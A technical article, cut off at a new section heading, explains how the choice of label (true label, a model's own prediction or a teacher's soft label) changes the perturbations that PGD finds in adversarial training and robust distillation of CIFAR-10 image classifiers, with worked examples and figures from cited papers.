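# Using a teacher's soft labels instead of true labels to choose perturbations in adversarial training

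## Adversarial training, distillation and where the label enters

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Small, deliberate changes to the pixels, too slight for a person to notice, can make an accurate classifier give a wrong answer. A picture changed in this way is called an adversarial example. The main defence is adversarial training, in which an algorithm searches for a harmful change to each training picture and the classifier learns from the changed version.

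The search pushes the classifier's prediction away from some label. The standard method uses the true label from the dataset. The search can instead use the classifier's own prediction on the unchanged picture, or the prediction of a teacher, a second model that is already trained. The choice of label determines which changed pictures the classifier trains on, and so affects how accurate and robust it becomes.

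### The budget and the min-max problem

The usual test bed is CIFAR-10, a dataset of 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. Researchers divide these by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. The perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$, limits how far the search may move each number, and on CIFAR-10 it is normally 8/255. Every one of the 3,072 values may go up or down by as much as 8 of its 255 levels, independently of the others. If $x$ is the picture and $\delta$ the change, the allowed set is

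$$\mathcal{B}=\{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,\; x+\delta\in[0,1]^{d}\},$$

where $d$ is the number of pixel values and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute change to any of them.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the whole defence as one optimisation problem. Let $f_\theta(x)$ be the prediction of a network with weights $\theta$, $y$ the true label, and $\ell$ a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Then training should solve

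$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{B}}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation keeps the weights fixed and searches for the allowed change to the picture that gives the highest loss. The outer minimisation then keeps that change fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. If the loss is small at the true inner maximum, no allowed change can make the network misclassify that picture.

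In practice, training alternates between the two, attacking a batch of pictures and then updating the weights on the result before taking the next batch. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the search finds a true maximum, because the gradient at that maximum then gives a descent direction for the whole min-max problem. Neither condition holds exactly for a real network, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training.

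### Projected gradient descent

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which, despite its name, increases the loss here.

1. Start from the picture plus a small random change within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, which gives the direction in which each value should move to raise the loss.
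3. Keep only the sign of each entry of the gradient, and move every pixel value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction.
4. Project: pull any value that has left the budget, or the range from 0 to 1, back to the nearest allowed value. Then return to the second step.

As a formula, with $\Pi$ for the projection,

$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi\Big(x^{(t)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x^{(t)}),y\big)\Big).$$

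If a pixel has a value of 100 and the budget is 8, its allowed range is 92 to 108. With a random start at 103, a step of 2 and a gradient that stays positive, the value goes to 105, 107 and 109, and the projection returns it to 108. Taking the sign discards the size of the gradient, so a pixel with a weak effect on the loss moves as far as one with a strong effect. Moving the weak pixel doesn't reduce how far the strong one can move, because the budget applies to each pixel separately.

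Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with 7 PGD steps of size 2, on the 0 to 255 scale. The fast gradient sign method takes a single large step and needs less computation, but it failed as a training attack at this perturbation budget. The networks overfitted to the narrow set of changes it produces and had no robustness against PGD. To test the PGD search, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, which is good evidence that PGD finds about as high a loss as a gradient method can, though a rare, much higher peak could still exist.

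The gradient depends on the label $y$, so replacing $y$ with another target generally makes the same algorithm take a different path within the same perturbation budget.

### Cross-entropy, KL divergence and soft labels

A hard label puts all the probability on one class. A soft label spreads it over several, as the output of a model does. Write $q$ for the target distribution and $p$ for the prediction. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is

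$$\mathrm{CE}(q,p)=-\sum_i q_i\log p_i .$$

For a hard label on class $y$ this reduces to $-\log p_y$, and only the probability of the true class counts. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $p$ is from $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}=\mathrm{CE}(q,p)-H(q),\qquad H(q)=-\sum_i q_i\log q_i .$$

$H(q)$ is the entropy of the target, which is high when the target is uncertain and zero for a hard label.

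Suppose a teacher gives a picture of a cat the soft label 0.70 cat, 0.25 dog, 0.05 deer, and after an attack the student predicts 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10 for the same classes. With natural logarithms, the cross-entropy with the hard label "cat" is 1.61. With the soft label it is 1.33, made up of the teacher's entropy, 0.75, and the KL divergence, 0.58. Reversing the order of the two distributions changes the divergence to 0.54.

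If $q$ is constant, so is $H(q)$, and the two losses produce identical updates to the student's weights. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) prove this in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* for a fixed teacher prediction and a fixed adversarial example. The two losses are no longer equivalent when $q$ changes with the input.

### Knowledge distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, proposed it as a way to compress a large network or a group of networks into a small one. They argued that the small probabilities a model gives to wrong classes carry information. For example, a picture of a BMW has a very small chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck but a far smaller chance of being mistaken for a carrot, and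 a hard label omits this difference.

On confident predictions those small probabilities hardly affect the loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide the network's raw class scores, its logits, by a temperature $\tau$ before turning them into probabilities, and a higher $\tau$ gives a softer distribution. With $S^\tau$ and $T^\tau$ for the student's and the teacher's predictions at that temperature, the loss in its common modern form is

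$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,S(x)\big)+\alpha\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T^\tau(x)\,\|\,S^\tau(x)\big).$$

The weight $\alpha$ (not the PGD step size) sets the relative influence of the true label and the teacher. Gradients from soft labels shrink as $1/\tau^2$, so the factor $\tau^2$ keeps this balance from changing with the temperature.

In Hinton and colleagues' test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller, unregularised network made 146. The small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft labels. They then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected its bias for that class, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, so the soft labels on other digits must have contained a good deal of information about what a 3 looks like.

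### A label enters twice

In the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues the label $y$ appears once on paper, but the training procedure uses it at two separate moments. PGD needs a label to compute the direction of attack. The weight update then needs one to decide what the network should have predicted on the attacked picture. Nothing forces the two to be the same. Written out, with a target $q_{\text{attack}}$ for the search and a target $q_{\text{train}}$ for the weights, the procedure is

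$$\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{B}}\ \ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,q_{\text{attack}}\big),\qquad \text{then lower}\quad \ell_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^{*}),\,q_{\text{train}}\big).$$

*Adversarial Training*, a survey of the field by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), gives a general algorithm of this form, in which one function modifies the label for the attack and another modifies it for training.

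Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD), which Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, introduced, uses different labels in the two places. It trains the student to reproduce, on attacked pictures, what a robust teacher predicts on the clean ones:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\alpha\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T^\tau(x)\,\|\,S_\theta^\tau(x+\delta^{*})\big)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,S_\theta(x)\big)\Big],\qquad \delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{B}}\mathrm{CE}\big(y,S_\theta(x+\delta)\big).$$

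(The loss is written here with the teacher first inside the KL term, as Melis and colleagues write it; Goldblum and colleagues put the student first.) The attack runs PGD against the student for 10 steps of 2/255, using the true label and not the teacher. Goldblum and colleagues set $\alpha=1$ in most of their experiments, which removes the second term from the loss. The true label then affects the student only through the choice of perturbation.

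Danskin's theorem no longer quite covers this problem, since the search maximises one loss and the update lowers another, but the method still works well. The figures below are from Goldblum and colleagues, for the same small student, a MobileNetV2, on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test pictures that the model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a 20-step PGD attack.

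| Training of the student | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no teacher | 80.50% | 46.90% |
| Plain distillation, ordinary teacher | 93.53% | 0.0% |
| Plain distillation, robust teacher | 76.86% | 38.21% |
| ARD, ordinary teacher | 84.18% | 44.61% |
| ARD, robust teacher | 79.47% | 50.22% |

All four teachers are ResNet-18 networks, and "robust" means that the teacher was adversarially trained. With an ordinary teacher, which is not robust, adding the attack to training raises the student's robust accuracy from 0 to 44.61%. With a robust teacher, a student trained only on clean images reaches 38.21%. Either the attack or a robust teacher alone therefore provides a good part of the robustness, but the best result needs both. The ARD student also outperforms its robust teacher, which scores 44.46%.

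Goldblum and colleagues also tried an attack that maximises KL divergence instead of cross-entropy. They report in an appendix that it lowered clean accuracy without improving robust accuracy, and they kept the true label. *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (Zi, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) compares six methods by the losses they use in the attack and in training. Four choose perturbations using the true label, one uses the model's own prediction on the clean input, and the paper's own method, RSLAD, uses the teacher's.

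### Why small models need robust teachers

Phones and vehicles often have room only for a small network, and adversarial training works poorly on small networks. A robust classifier has to assign the same class to every perturbation of a picture within the budget, which takes a more complicated boundary between classes than classifying the clean pictures alone. When Mądry and colleagues trained their smallest networks against PGD, some networks predicted the same class for every input, although they learned well when trained on clean pictures.

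Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, measured the difference. For each of several architectures, they trained 60 models, using six robust training methods and ten random seeds, and counted the training pictures that all 60 misclassified when each model was at its most robust. There were 8,979 such pictures for MobileNetV2 and 1,559 for the much larger WideResNet-34-10.

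In distillation, a large network goes through the difficult robust training, and a smaller student then learns from its soft labels. A MobileNetV2 student has about 5% of the parameters of the WideResNet teacher that Goldblum and colleagues used and needs about 1.4% of the arithmetic for each prediction. Training the student by ARD takes about as long as ordinary adversarial training, because the teacher's predictions on the clean images can be computed once and stored. But a more robust teacher does not reliably produce a more robust student, and much of Lee and Chung's paper is about why.

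### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy is measured against the true label, whatever target was used in training. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adversarial example as a nearby input whose predicted class differs from the true one, and robust accuracy follows from that definition. If a model only had to keep its own clean prediction, one that answers "cat" to everything would be perfectly robust. Measuring agreement with the teacher instead would give a student credit for copying the teacher's mistakes. Robust accuracy also can't exceed clean accuracy, because the perturbation budget includes no change at all, so an image that the model gets wrong when clean counts as a failure under attack too.

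The true label is an imperfect standard for attacked images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a small experiment in which people classified the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 test images that a leading robust model got wrong. People got many of them wrong too. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set was about 90%, so 100% is probably not a sensible goal.

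Measured robust accuracy also depends on the strength of the attack, because a weak attack misses adversarial examples and gives too high a value. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, now the common standard, which combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with cross-entropy and one with a loss that does not fade when the model is very confident. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and queries the model up to 5,000 times. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models with AutoAttack. For all but two, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and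 for 13 the difference was more than 10 points.

Robust accuracies are comparable only under the same attack. In Zi and colleagues' experiments, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 scores 49.11% under PGD and 45.83% under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. The 98 models listed on the leaderboard average 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy.

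Gradient masking is one of two effects that can distort a comparison between targets. It makes a model appear robust because the model's gradients do not lead the attack towards adversarial examples that exist. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of the nine defences they examined from one 2018 conference relied on gradient masking, and they broke six of the seven completely.

Robust overfitting is a fall in robust test accuracy late in training while robust accuracy on the training set still rises. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that the robust test error of a CIFAR-10 model rose from 43.2% at its best point to 51.4% at the end of training. Stopping standard adversarial training at the best point was enough to match TRADES, a newer method that had seemed a clear advance with a reported error of 43.4%. A new attack target can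 likewise look better than an existing one if its model is taken from the best point in training and the other model from the end.

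## How the target changes the direction of the attack

The attack target is the label or distribution that the search pushes the student's prediction away from, and published methods use four kinds. Standard adversarial training and ARD use the true label. TRADES (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) uses the model's own prediction on the clean picture. RSLAD (Zi and colleagues) uses the teacher's prediction on the clean picture. AdaAD (2023) uses the teacher's prediction on the perturbed picture, so its target changes during the search. *Dynamic Guidance Adversarial Distillation with Enhanced Teacher Knowledge* (2024) describes AdaAD as searching for perturbed inputs on which the student and the teacher disagree most.

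The table gives the loss that each search maximises, where $S$ is the student and $T$ is the teacher. The order of the arguments in the KL terms follows *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2025).

| Attack target | Inner loss | Example | Gradients needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| True label | $\mathrm{CE}(y, S(x+\delta))$ | Standard adversarial training, ARD | Student |
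| Own prediction | $\mathrm{KL}(S(x)\parallel S(x+\delta))$ | TRADES | Student |
| Fixed teacher | $\mathrm{KL}(T(x)\parallel S(x+\delta))$ | RSLAD | Student |
| Moving teacher | $\mathrm{KL}(T(x+\delta)\parallel S(x+\delta))$ | AdaAD | Student and teacher |

With the own-prediction target, the program computes $S(x)$ once before the search and then treats it as a constant. The fixed teacher target adds one run of the teacher on the clean picture. The moving teacher target takes much more computation, because every step of the search also needs the gradient of the teacher, which is usually the larger network. Lee and Chung made this search nearly four times faster by computing a teacher gradient once per picture and estimating the later changes from it.

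In Lee and Chung's experiments, all the methods use ten attack steps of size 2/255 within a perturbation budget of 8/255, so their attacks differ only in the loss.

### The gradient for a fixed target

Let $z$ be the student's logits on the perturbed picture $x'=x+\delta$, let $p$ be the probabilities that follow from them, and let $q$ be a target that stays constant during the search. By the definition of the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, $\log p_i = z_i-\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The entries of $q$ add up to 1, so the cross-entropy is

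$$\mathrm{CE}(q,p)=-\sum_i q_i z_i+\log\sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The derivative of the last term with respect to $z_i$ is $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is $p_i$. Therefore

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CE}(q,p)}{\partial z_i}=p_i-q_i .$$

Melis and colleagues give the same formula for the training loss, where it leads to an update of the weights. In the attack, the chain rule carries it back to the pixels instead. Let $J$ be the student's Jacobian, a matrix with one row per class and one column per pixel value, whose entries measure how fast each logit rises as each pixel value rises. Then

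$$\nabla_{x'}\mathrm{CE}(q,p)=J^{\top}(p-q)=\sum_i (p_i-q_i)\,\nabla_{x'}z_i .$$

The Jacobian $J$ depends on the student and the current picture but not on the target. Two attacks at the same picture therefore have the same $J$ and differ only in the weights $p-q$. The attack pushes a class's logit up if its weight is positive and down if its weight is negative.

A hard label is the special case in which $q$ is 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. The weight of the true class is then $p_y-1$, which is always negative, and the weight of every other class is its current probability $p_i$, which is always positive. The attack therefore lowers the true class and raises all the others, the most probable one most. With a soft label, the attack raises any class, including the true one, to which the student gives more probability than the target does, and lowers any class to which it gives less.

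Write $e_y$ for the one-hot label. The weights for a soft label then split into two parts:

$$p-q=(p-e_y)+(e_y-q).$$

The first part is the true-label attack. The second part does not depend on the student. It pushes the true class up by $1-q_y$ and every other class down by $q_i$, so it always opposes the first. When the student is confident and correct, $p$ is close to $e_y$, so the first part is small and the second can dominate. When the student already assigns most of its probability to a wrong class, the first part is large and the soft label changes the direction much less.

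When the teacher's soft label $q$ is fixed, replacing cross-entropy with $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ only subtracts the constant $H(q)$, so PGD from the same start follows the same path. When $q$ is recomputed on the perturbed image, it changes with the image, and the attack gradient includes a term that passes through the teacher in addition to $J^{\top}(p-q)$.

A distillation temperature $\tau$ changes the weights to $(p^\tau-q^\tau)/\tau$, where $p^\tau$ and $q^\tau$ are the softened distributions. The sign step removes the factor $1/\tau$, but the softer probabilities can still change the direction. Zi and colleagues fix $\tau$ at 1 because they found that a robust teacher's labels make a higher temperature unnecessary.

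### A three-class example

Suppose the student assigns the probabilities $p=(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ for cat, dog and deer to a picture of a cat. The table shows the weights that four targets produce.

| Target | $q$ | Weights $p-q$ |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label | (1, 0, 0) | (−0.40, 0.30, 0.10) |
| Soft label | (0.70, 0.10, 0.20) | (−0.10, 0.20, −0.10) |
| Confident soft label | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | (−0.38, 0.29, 0.09) |
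| Half hard label, half soft label | (0.85, 0.05, 0.10) | (−0.25, 0.25, 0) |

With the hard label, the attack lowers "cat" and raises both "dog" and "deer". With the soft label in the second row, it still lowers "cat" and raises "dog", but it also lowers "deer". The student gives "deer" 0.1 and the teacher gives it 0.2, so making "deer" less likely moves the student's prediction further from the teacher's.

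This reversal makes PGD move some pixels in the opposite direction. Suppose a pixel affects only the "deer" logit, which rises by 1 for each unit increase in the pixel's value. The gradient for that pixel is 0.1 with the hard label and −0.1 with the soft label. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so it moves the pixel a full step up with the hard label and a full step down with the soft label. A pixel that mainly separates cats from dogs moves the same way under both targets.

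The confident soft label gives almost the same attack as the true label. Its weight vector is less than one degree from the hard label's, while the softer label's is 44 degrees away. These angles are between weight vectors, and the Jacobian changes them when it maps the weights to the pixels. How far a teacher's label changes the attack therefore depends on how much probability the teacher leaves for the other classes. Zi and colleagues plotted the average labels of a robust and an ordinary teacher for two CIFAR-10 classes, and the ordinary teacher's labels were more concentrated on the true class. An attack on an ordinary teacher's prediction should therefore be much like an attack on the true label, at least where the teacher is right.

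A robust teacher can be very confident too. Lee and Chung found this in several of the most robust public models, even on pictures attacked against the student. To study the effect of confidence, they mixed a teacher's prediction with the one-hot label in varying proportions:

$$t_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,T(x)+\alpha\,e_y .$$

When the attack uses such a mixture as its target, its weights combine those for the teacher's soft labels and those for the true label in the same proportions, because $p-t_\alpha=(1-\alpha)(p-T(x))+\alpha(p-e_y)$. In the example, the push on "deer" is zero at $\alpha=0.5$, as the last row of the table shows. The attack lowers "deer" when $\alpha$ is smaller than this and raises it when $\alpha$ is larger.

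### The order of the arguments in KL

$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, with the student first, gives a different attack. Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *STEPS*, a paper on training language models to reason, set the two gradients side by side. In the notation used here they are

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}{\partial z_i}=p_i-q_i,\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}{\partial z_i}=p_i\Big(\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\Big).$$

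For the student and soft label in the second row of the table, the first formula gives (−0.10, 0.20, −0.10) and the second gives (−0.19, 0.28, −0.09). The signs agree, but the first attack weights "cat" and "deer" equally, while the second puts about twice as much weight on "cat" as on "deer". The two directions are about 12 degrees apart.

The gap is larger for classes to which the student gives almost no probability, because the second formula multiplies everything by $p_i$. Wang and colleagues give the example of a token with a probability of 0.2 from the teacher and 0.001 from the student. The first gradient for that token is −0.199 and the second is about −0.007. An attack on $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ therefore keeps lowering the student's probability for a class with a higher teacher probability, however small the student's already is, and the loss has no upper limit. An attack on $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$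 soon has little gradient left for that class, and its loss can never exceed $-\log$ of the smallest probability in $q$. The loss reaches this maximum when the student gives all its probability to the class with the lowest teacher probability. With the soft label (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), the loss is 2.30 if the student is certain of "dog" and 1.61 if it is certain of "deer". With a hard label, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is infinite unless the student gives the true class a probability of 1, so it is useless as a loss there.

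A paper's notation does not reliably show which of the two a method maximises. Zi and colleagues write RSLAD's inner loss as $\mathrm{KL}(S(x'),T(x))$, with the student first, while Lee and Chung write the same method's loss with the teacher first. *MMARD* (2025), which uses a moving teacher target, writes $\mathrm{KL}(S(x'),T(x'))$.

A likely reason is the software. In PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, the standard function for this loss is *KLDivLoss*, which takes the model's output first and the target second. Its documentation warns that this "differs from the standard mathematical notation". A call with the student first and the teacher second therefore computes $\mathrm{KL}(T\,\|\,S)$. Torchattacks, an open-source collection of attacks, includes a TRADES-style attack that passes the perturbed prediction first and the clean prediction second. It therefore maximises $\mathrm{KL}(S(x)\,\|\,S(x+\delta))$,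 although Zi and colleagues write the TRADES loss in the reverse order.

Anyone who reimplements a method should therefore check the released code, which also helps with misprints. For example, Zi and colleagues' main formula for RSLAD has the inner search maximise $\mathrm{KL}(S(x),T(x))$, which does not contain the perturbation, so the search would have nothing to optimise. Their summary table gives the intended loss, with $S(x')$ in place of $S(x)$.

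By default, the same PyTorch function also averages over both classes and images, which makes the loss ten times too small on CIFAR-10. This doesn't affect the attack, because PGD ignores the size of the gradient, but it changes the balance between the KL term and any other term in the weight update.

### When the attack makes the student more confident

With a hard label, the attack always tries to lower the student's confidence in the true class. With a soft label, it tries to raise that confidence whenever it is already higher than the teacher's. A two-class example, with illustrative numbers that don't come from a trained network, shows what can then go wrong.

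Let the teacher give the right class a probability of 0.9. Let $s$ be the student's logit for the right class minus its logit for the wrong one, so that the student is correct when $s$ is positive. The cross-entropy with the teacher's label is then

$$L(s)=\log(1+e^{-s})+0.1\,s ,$$

and without the term $0.1\,s$ it is the cross-entropy with the true label.

| Student's logit $s$ | Probability of the right class | Loss with true label | Loss with soft label |
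|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 1.213 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.413 |
| 2.20 | 0.900 | 0.105 | 0.325 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.507 |
| 7 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.701 |

The loss with the true label falls steadily as $s$ rises. The loss with the soft label is lowest at $s=2.20$, where the student's prediction exactly matches the teacher's, and rises on both sides. A search can therefore increase the soft-label loss by making the student either less or more confident.

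Suppose the student starts at $s=3$ on the clean picture and the budget allows the attack to move $s$ by at most 2, so it can reach anything between 1 and 5. The soft loss is 0.413 at 1 and 0.507 at 5, which is its maximum over this range. An attack that maximizes the soft loss therefore moves $s$ to 5 and makes the student more confident in the right answer, and a better search algorithm would not change this. An attack on the true label moves $s$ to 1 instead.

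Now let the budget allow a change of 4, so that $s$ can reach anything from −1 to 7. At −1 the student is wrong and the soft loss is 1.213, which is the true maximum. But gradient ascent never gets there. At $s=3$ the slope is $0.953-0.9=0.053$, which is positive, so the search climbs to 7 and stops at a loss of 0.701. It misses an adversarial example that the true-label attack would find. A random start could help if it happened to land on the other side of the valley, below 2.20. Zi and colleagues start RSLAD's search from a random change of only 0.001, about 3% of the budget, which will rarely be enough for that. (An attack on the student's own prediction starts exactly at the bottom of the valley, where the gradient is zero.)

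The soft loss can thus rank a harmless input above a dangerous one. At $s=7$ the student is almost certain of the right answer and the loss is 0.701, while at $s=0$ the student is close to getting it wrong and the loss is only 0.693. This happens because the search selects for disagreement with the teacher, which includes overconfidence. The next weight update lowers the student's confidence at $s=7$ towards 0.9, which brings it closer to the teacher but does not directly address the adversarial example at −1.

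If the search has found the true maximum, a low soft loss can still show that no allowed change makes the student wrong. In this example, every input that the student gets wrong has a loss of at least 0.693, so a maximum below that rules out errors within the budget. However, the search can miss the true maximum, as in the second case, where it returns 0.701 instead of 1.213.

With more than two classes, the outcome is less clear. Even when the student is more confident than the teacher in the true class, the attack may raise a rival class as well as the true one, and the Jacobian determines which rises more.

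### True-label cross-entropy is only a stand-in for error

In the two-class example, the true-label attack avoids this problem because its loss rises exactly as the student's margin shrinks. With three or more classes, it can fail too. A defender wants to know whether any allowed change makes the classifier wrong. This error is either 0 or 1 and has no useful gradient, so attacks maximise cross-entropy instead. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that this substitution is sound for training the weights but not for the attack. Cross-entropy is, up to a constant factor, an upper bound on the error, so lowering it forces the error down, but raising it doesn't force the error up.

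Their counterexample compares two predictions, one spread almost evenly over all classes and one split between two. With ten classes, the first might give the true class a probability of 0.11, one rival 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The classifier is right, but the cross-entropy is 2.21. The second might give the true class 0.49 and one rival 0.51, which makes the classifier wrong with a cross-entropy of only 0.71. An attack that maximises cross-entropy and can reach either prediction will produce the first and miss the adversarial example.

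Robey and colleagues also give a small example of this with a linear classifier. The input has two coordinates, and the logits of the three classes are $-x_2$, $-x_1$ and $x_1$. The clean input is $(0,-1)$, the true class is the first, and the attack can move the input by a distance of up to 0.8. Cross-entropy is highest at $(0,-0.2)$, where the logits are 0.2, 0 and 0, so the classifier still correctly chooses the first class. But moving the input the same distance diagonally, to about $(0.57,-0.43)$, gives logits of 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the classifier chooses the third class.

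The formula $J^{\top}(p-q)$ explains the failure. At the clean input, the two wrong classes have the same probability, 0.21, so the true-label attack pushes both up equally. One rises as $x_1$ increases and the other falls, so the two pushes cancel and the attack never moves $x_1$.

A soft label can break this tie. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a teacher gives the three classes 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15. The weights at the clean input are then about −0.22, 0.16 and 0.06, so the attack raises the second class more than the third and decreases $x_1$. The soft loss is largest near $(-0.57,-0.44)$, where the second class has the highest logit, so the classifier is wrong. A soft label therefore doesn't always give the weaker attack, because it can direct the search towards one wrong class when the true label spreads it over several.

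Robey and colleagues keep the true label but replace cross-entropy with a margin. For each wrong class $j$, they run a separate search that maximises $z_j-z_y$, then keep the result with the largest margin. In each search, the weights are −1 for the true class, +1 for class $j$ and 0 for the rest, whatever the student's probabilities are. In the earlier example with cat, dog and deer, the search aimed at "dog" has the weights (−1, 1, 0). The hard-label weights are 14 degrees from that direction, and the weights of the softer label are 30 degrees from it. The equal mixture of the two labels happens to match it exactly.

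If the searches find the true maxima, this method finds an adversarial example whenever one exists. As a test of finished models, 30 steps of it gave robust accuracies within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's on nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 models, in about a fifth of the time on average.

Training with the margin attack changes robustness less than the theory might suggest. Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with ten steps of either the true-label cross-entropy attack or the margin attack, and tested them with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size. At the best point in training, robust accuracy was 44.36% with cross-entropy and 44.32% with margins. By the end of training, the first had fallen to 42.62% and the second only to 44.12%. The margin attack thus reduced robust overfitting but didn't raise the best robust accuracy, and it needed nine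 searches per picture instead of one. On real networks, the gap between cross-entropy and classification error seems to make true-label training only slightly less robust, as long as training stops at the right time.

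## Attacking the model's own prediction

An attack can use the model's own prediction on the clean image in place of the true label. It then searches for the perturbation that moves the model's output furthest from that prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct. Early researchers tried this both because some attacks that use the true label have a flaw and because they wanted to find perturbations for images that have no label.

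### Label leaking

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) trained a network on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, using the one-step fast gradient sign method with the true label. The network correctly classified 76.6% of clean photographs but 88.7% of photographs attacked by the same method with a budget of 8/255, so the attack had made them easier to classify.

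The single step adds or subtracts the same amount at every pixel, in a pattern that depends on the true label. Kurakin and colleagues believe that the network learns to recognise this simple pattern and uses it to predict the label, which they call label leaking. They say a label has leaked if the network classifies the picture correctly after an attack that uses the true label, but wrongly after a corresponding attack that doesn't.

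The effect vanished when the attack didn't use the true label. Kurakin and colleagues therefore recommend that one-step robustness tests attack the class the model predicts, or its full prediction on the clean input. But attacking the predicted class worked badly in training. The table compares the accuracy of models trained with different one-step attacks, all tested with the fast gradient sign method at 8/255.

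| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 37.9% |
| Away from the true label | 74.9% | 85.3% (inflated by leaking) |
| Away from the predicted class | 76.4% | 40.9% |
| Towards the least likely class | 76.3% | 76.2% |

The last attack also takes its target from the model's own prediction, stepping towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. The poor result from attacking the predicted class is hard to explain, because that attack is identical to the true-label attack on every picture the model classifies correctly.

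Label leaking vanished with multi-step attacks, presumably because their perturbations are less predictable. It is therefore not a reason to drop the true label from PGD, which is multi-step. One-step training had a worse problem than label leaking, as a network trained with the one-step least-likely-class attack reached only 3.0% accuracy against a multi-step version of that attack at 8/255.

### Virtual adversarial training

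Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, wanted classifiers that make fewer errors on ordinary pictures. They reasoned that a classifier's prediction should change little around each training picture, and that training should smooth it most in the direction where it changes fastest. To find that direction without a label, they use the current prediction as a "virtual" label:

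$$r^{*}=\arg\max_{\|r\|_2\le\varepsilon}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(S(x)\,\|\,S(x+r)\big).$$

Here the budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, not the change to each pixel. Training adds the KL divergence at $r^{*}$ to the usual cross-entropy, and unlabelled pictures can contribute to this term. The weight update treats $S(x)$ as a constant, so the gradient flows only through the prediction on the perturbed picture.

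On handwritten digits, with all labels available, the method lowered the test error from 1.11% to 0.64%. Adversarial training with the true label and the same kind of perturbation budget reached 0.71%, and the difference between the two methods is within the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, the method lowered the error from 6.67% to 5.81%, while random perturbations lowered it only to 6.30%. All these errors are on clean images, so they show that the model's own prediction can select useful perturbations, but not that it makes a model robust.

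### Why the gradient vanishes at the clean picture

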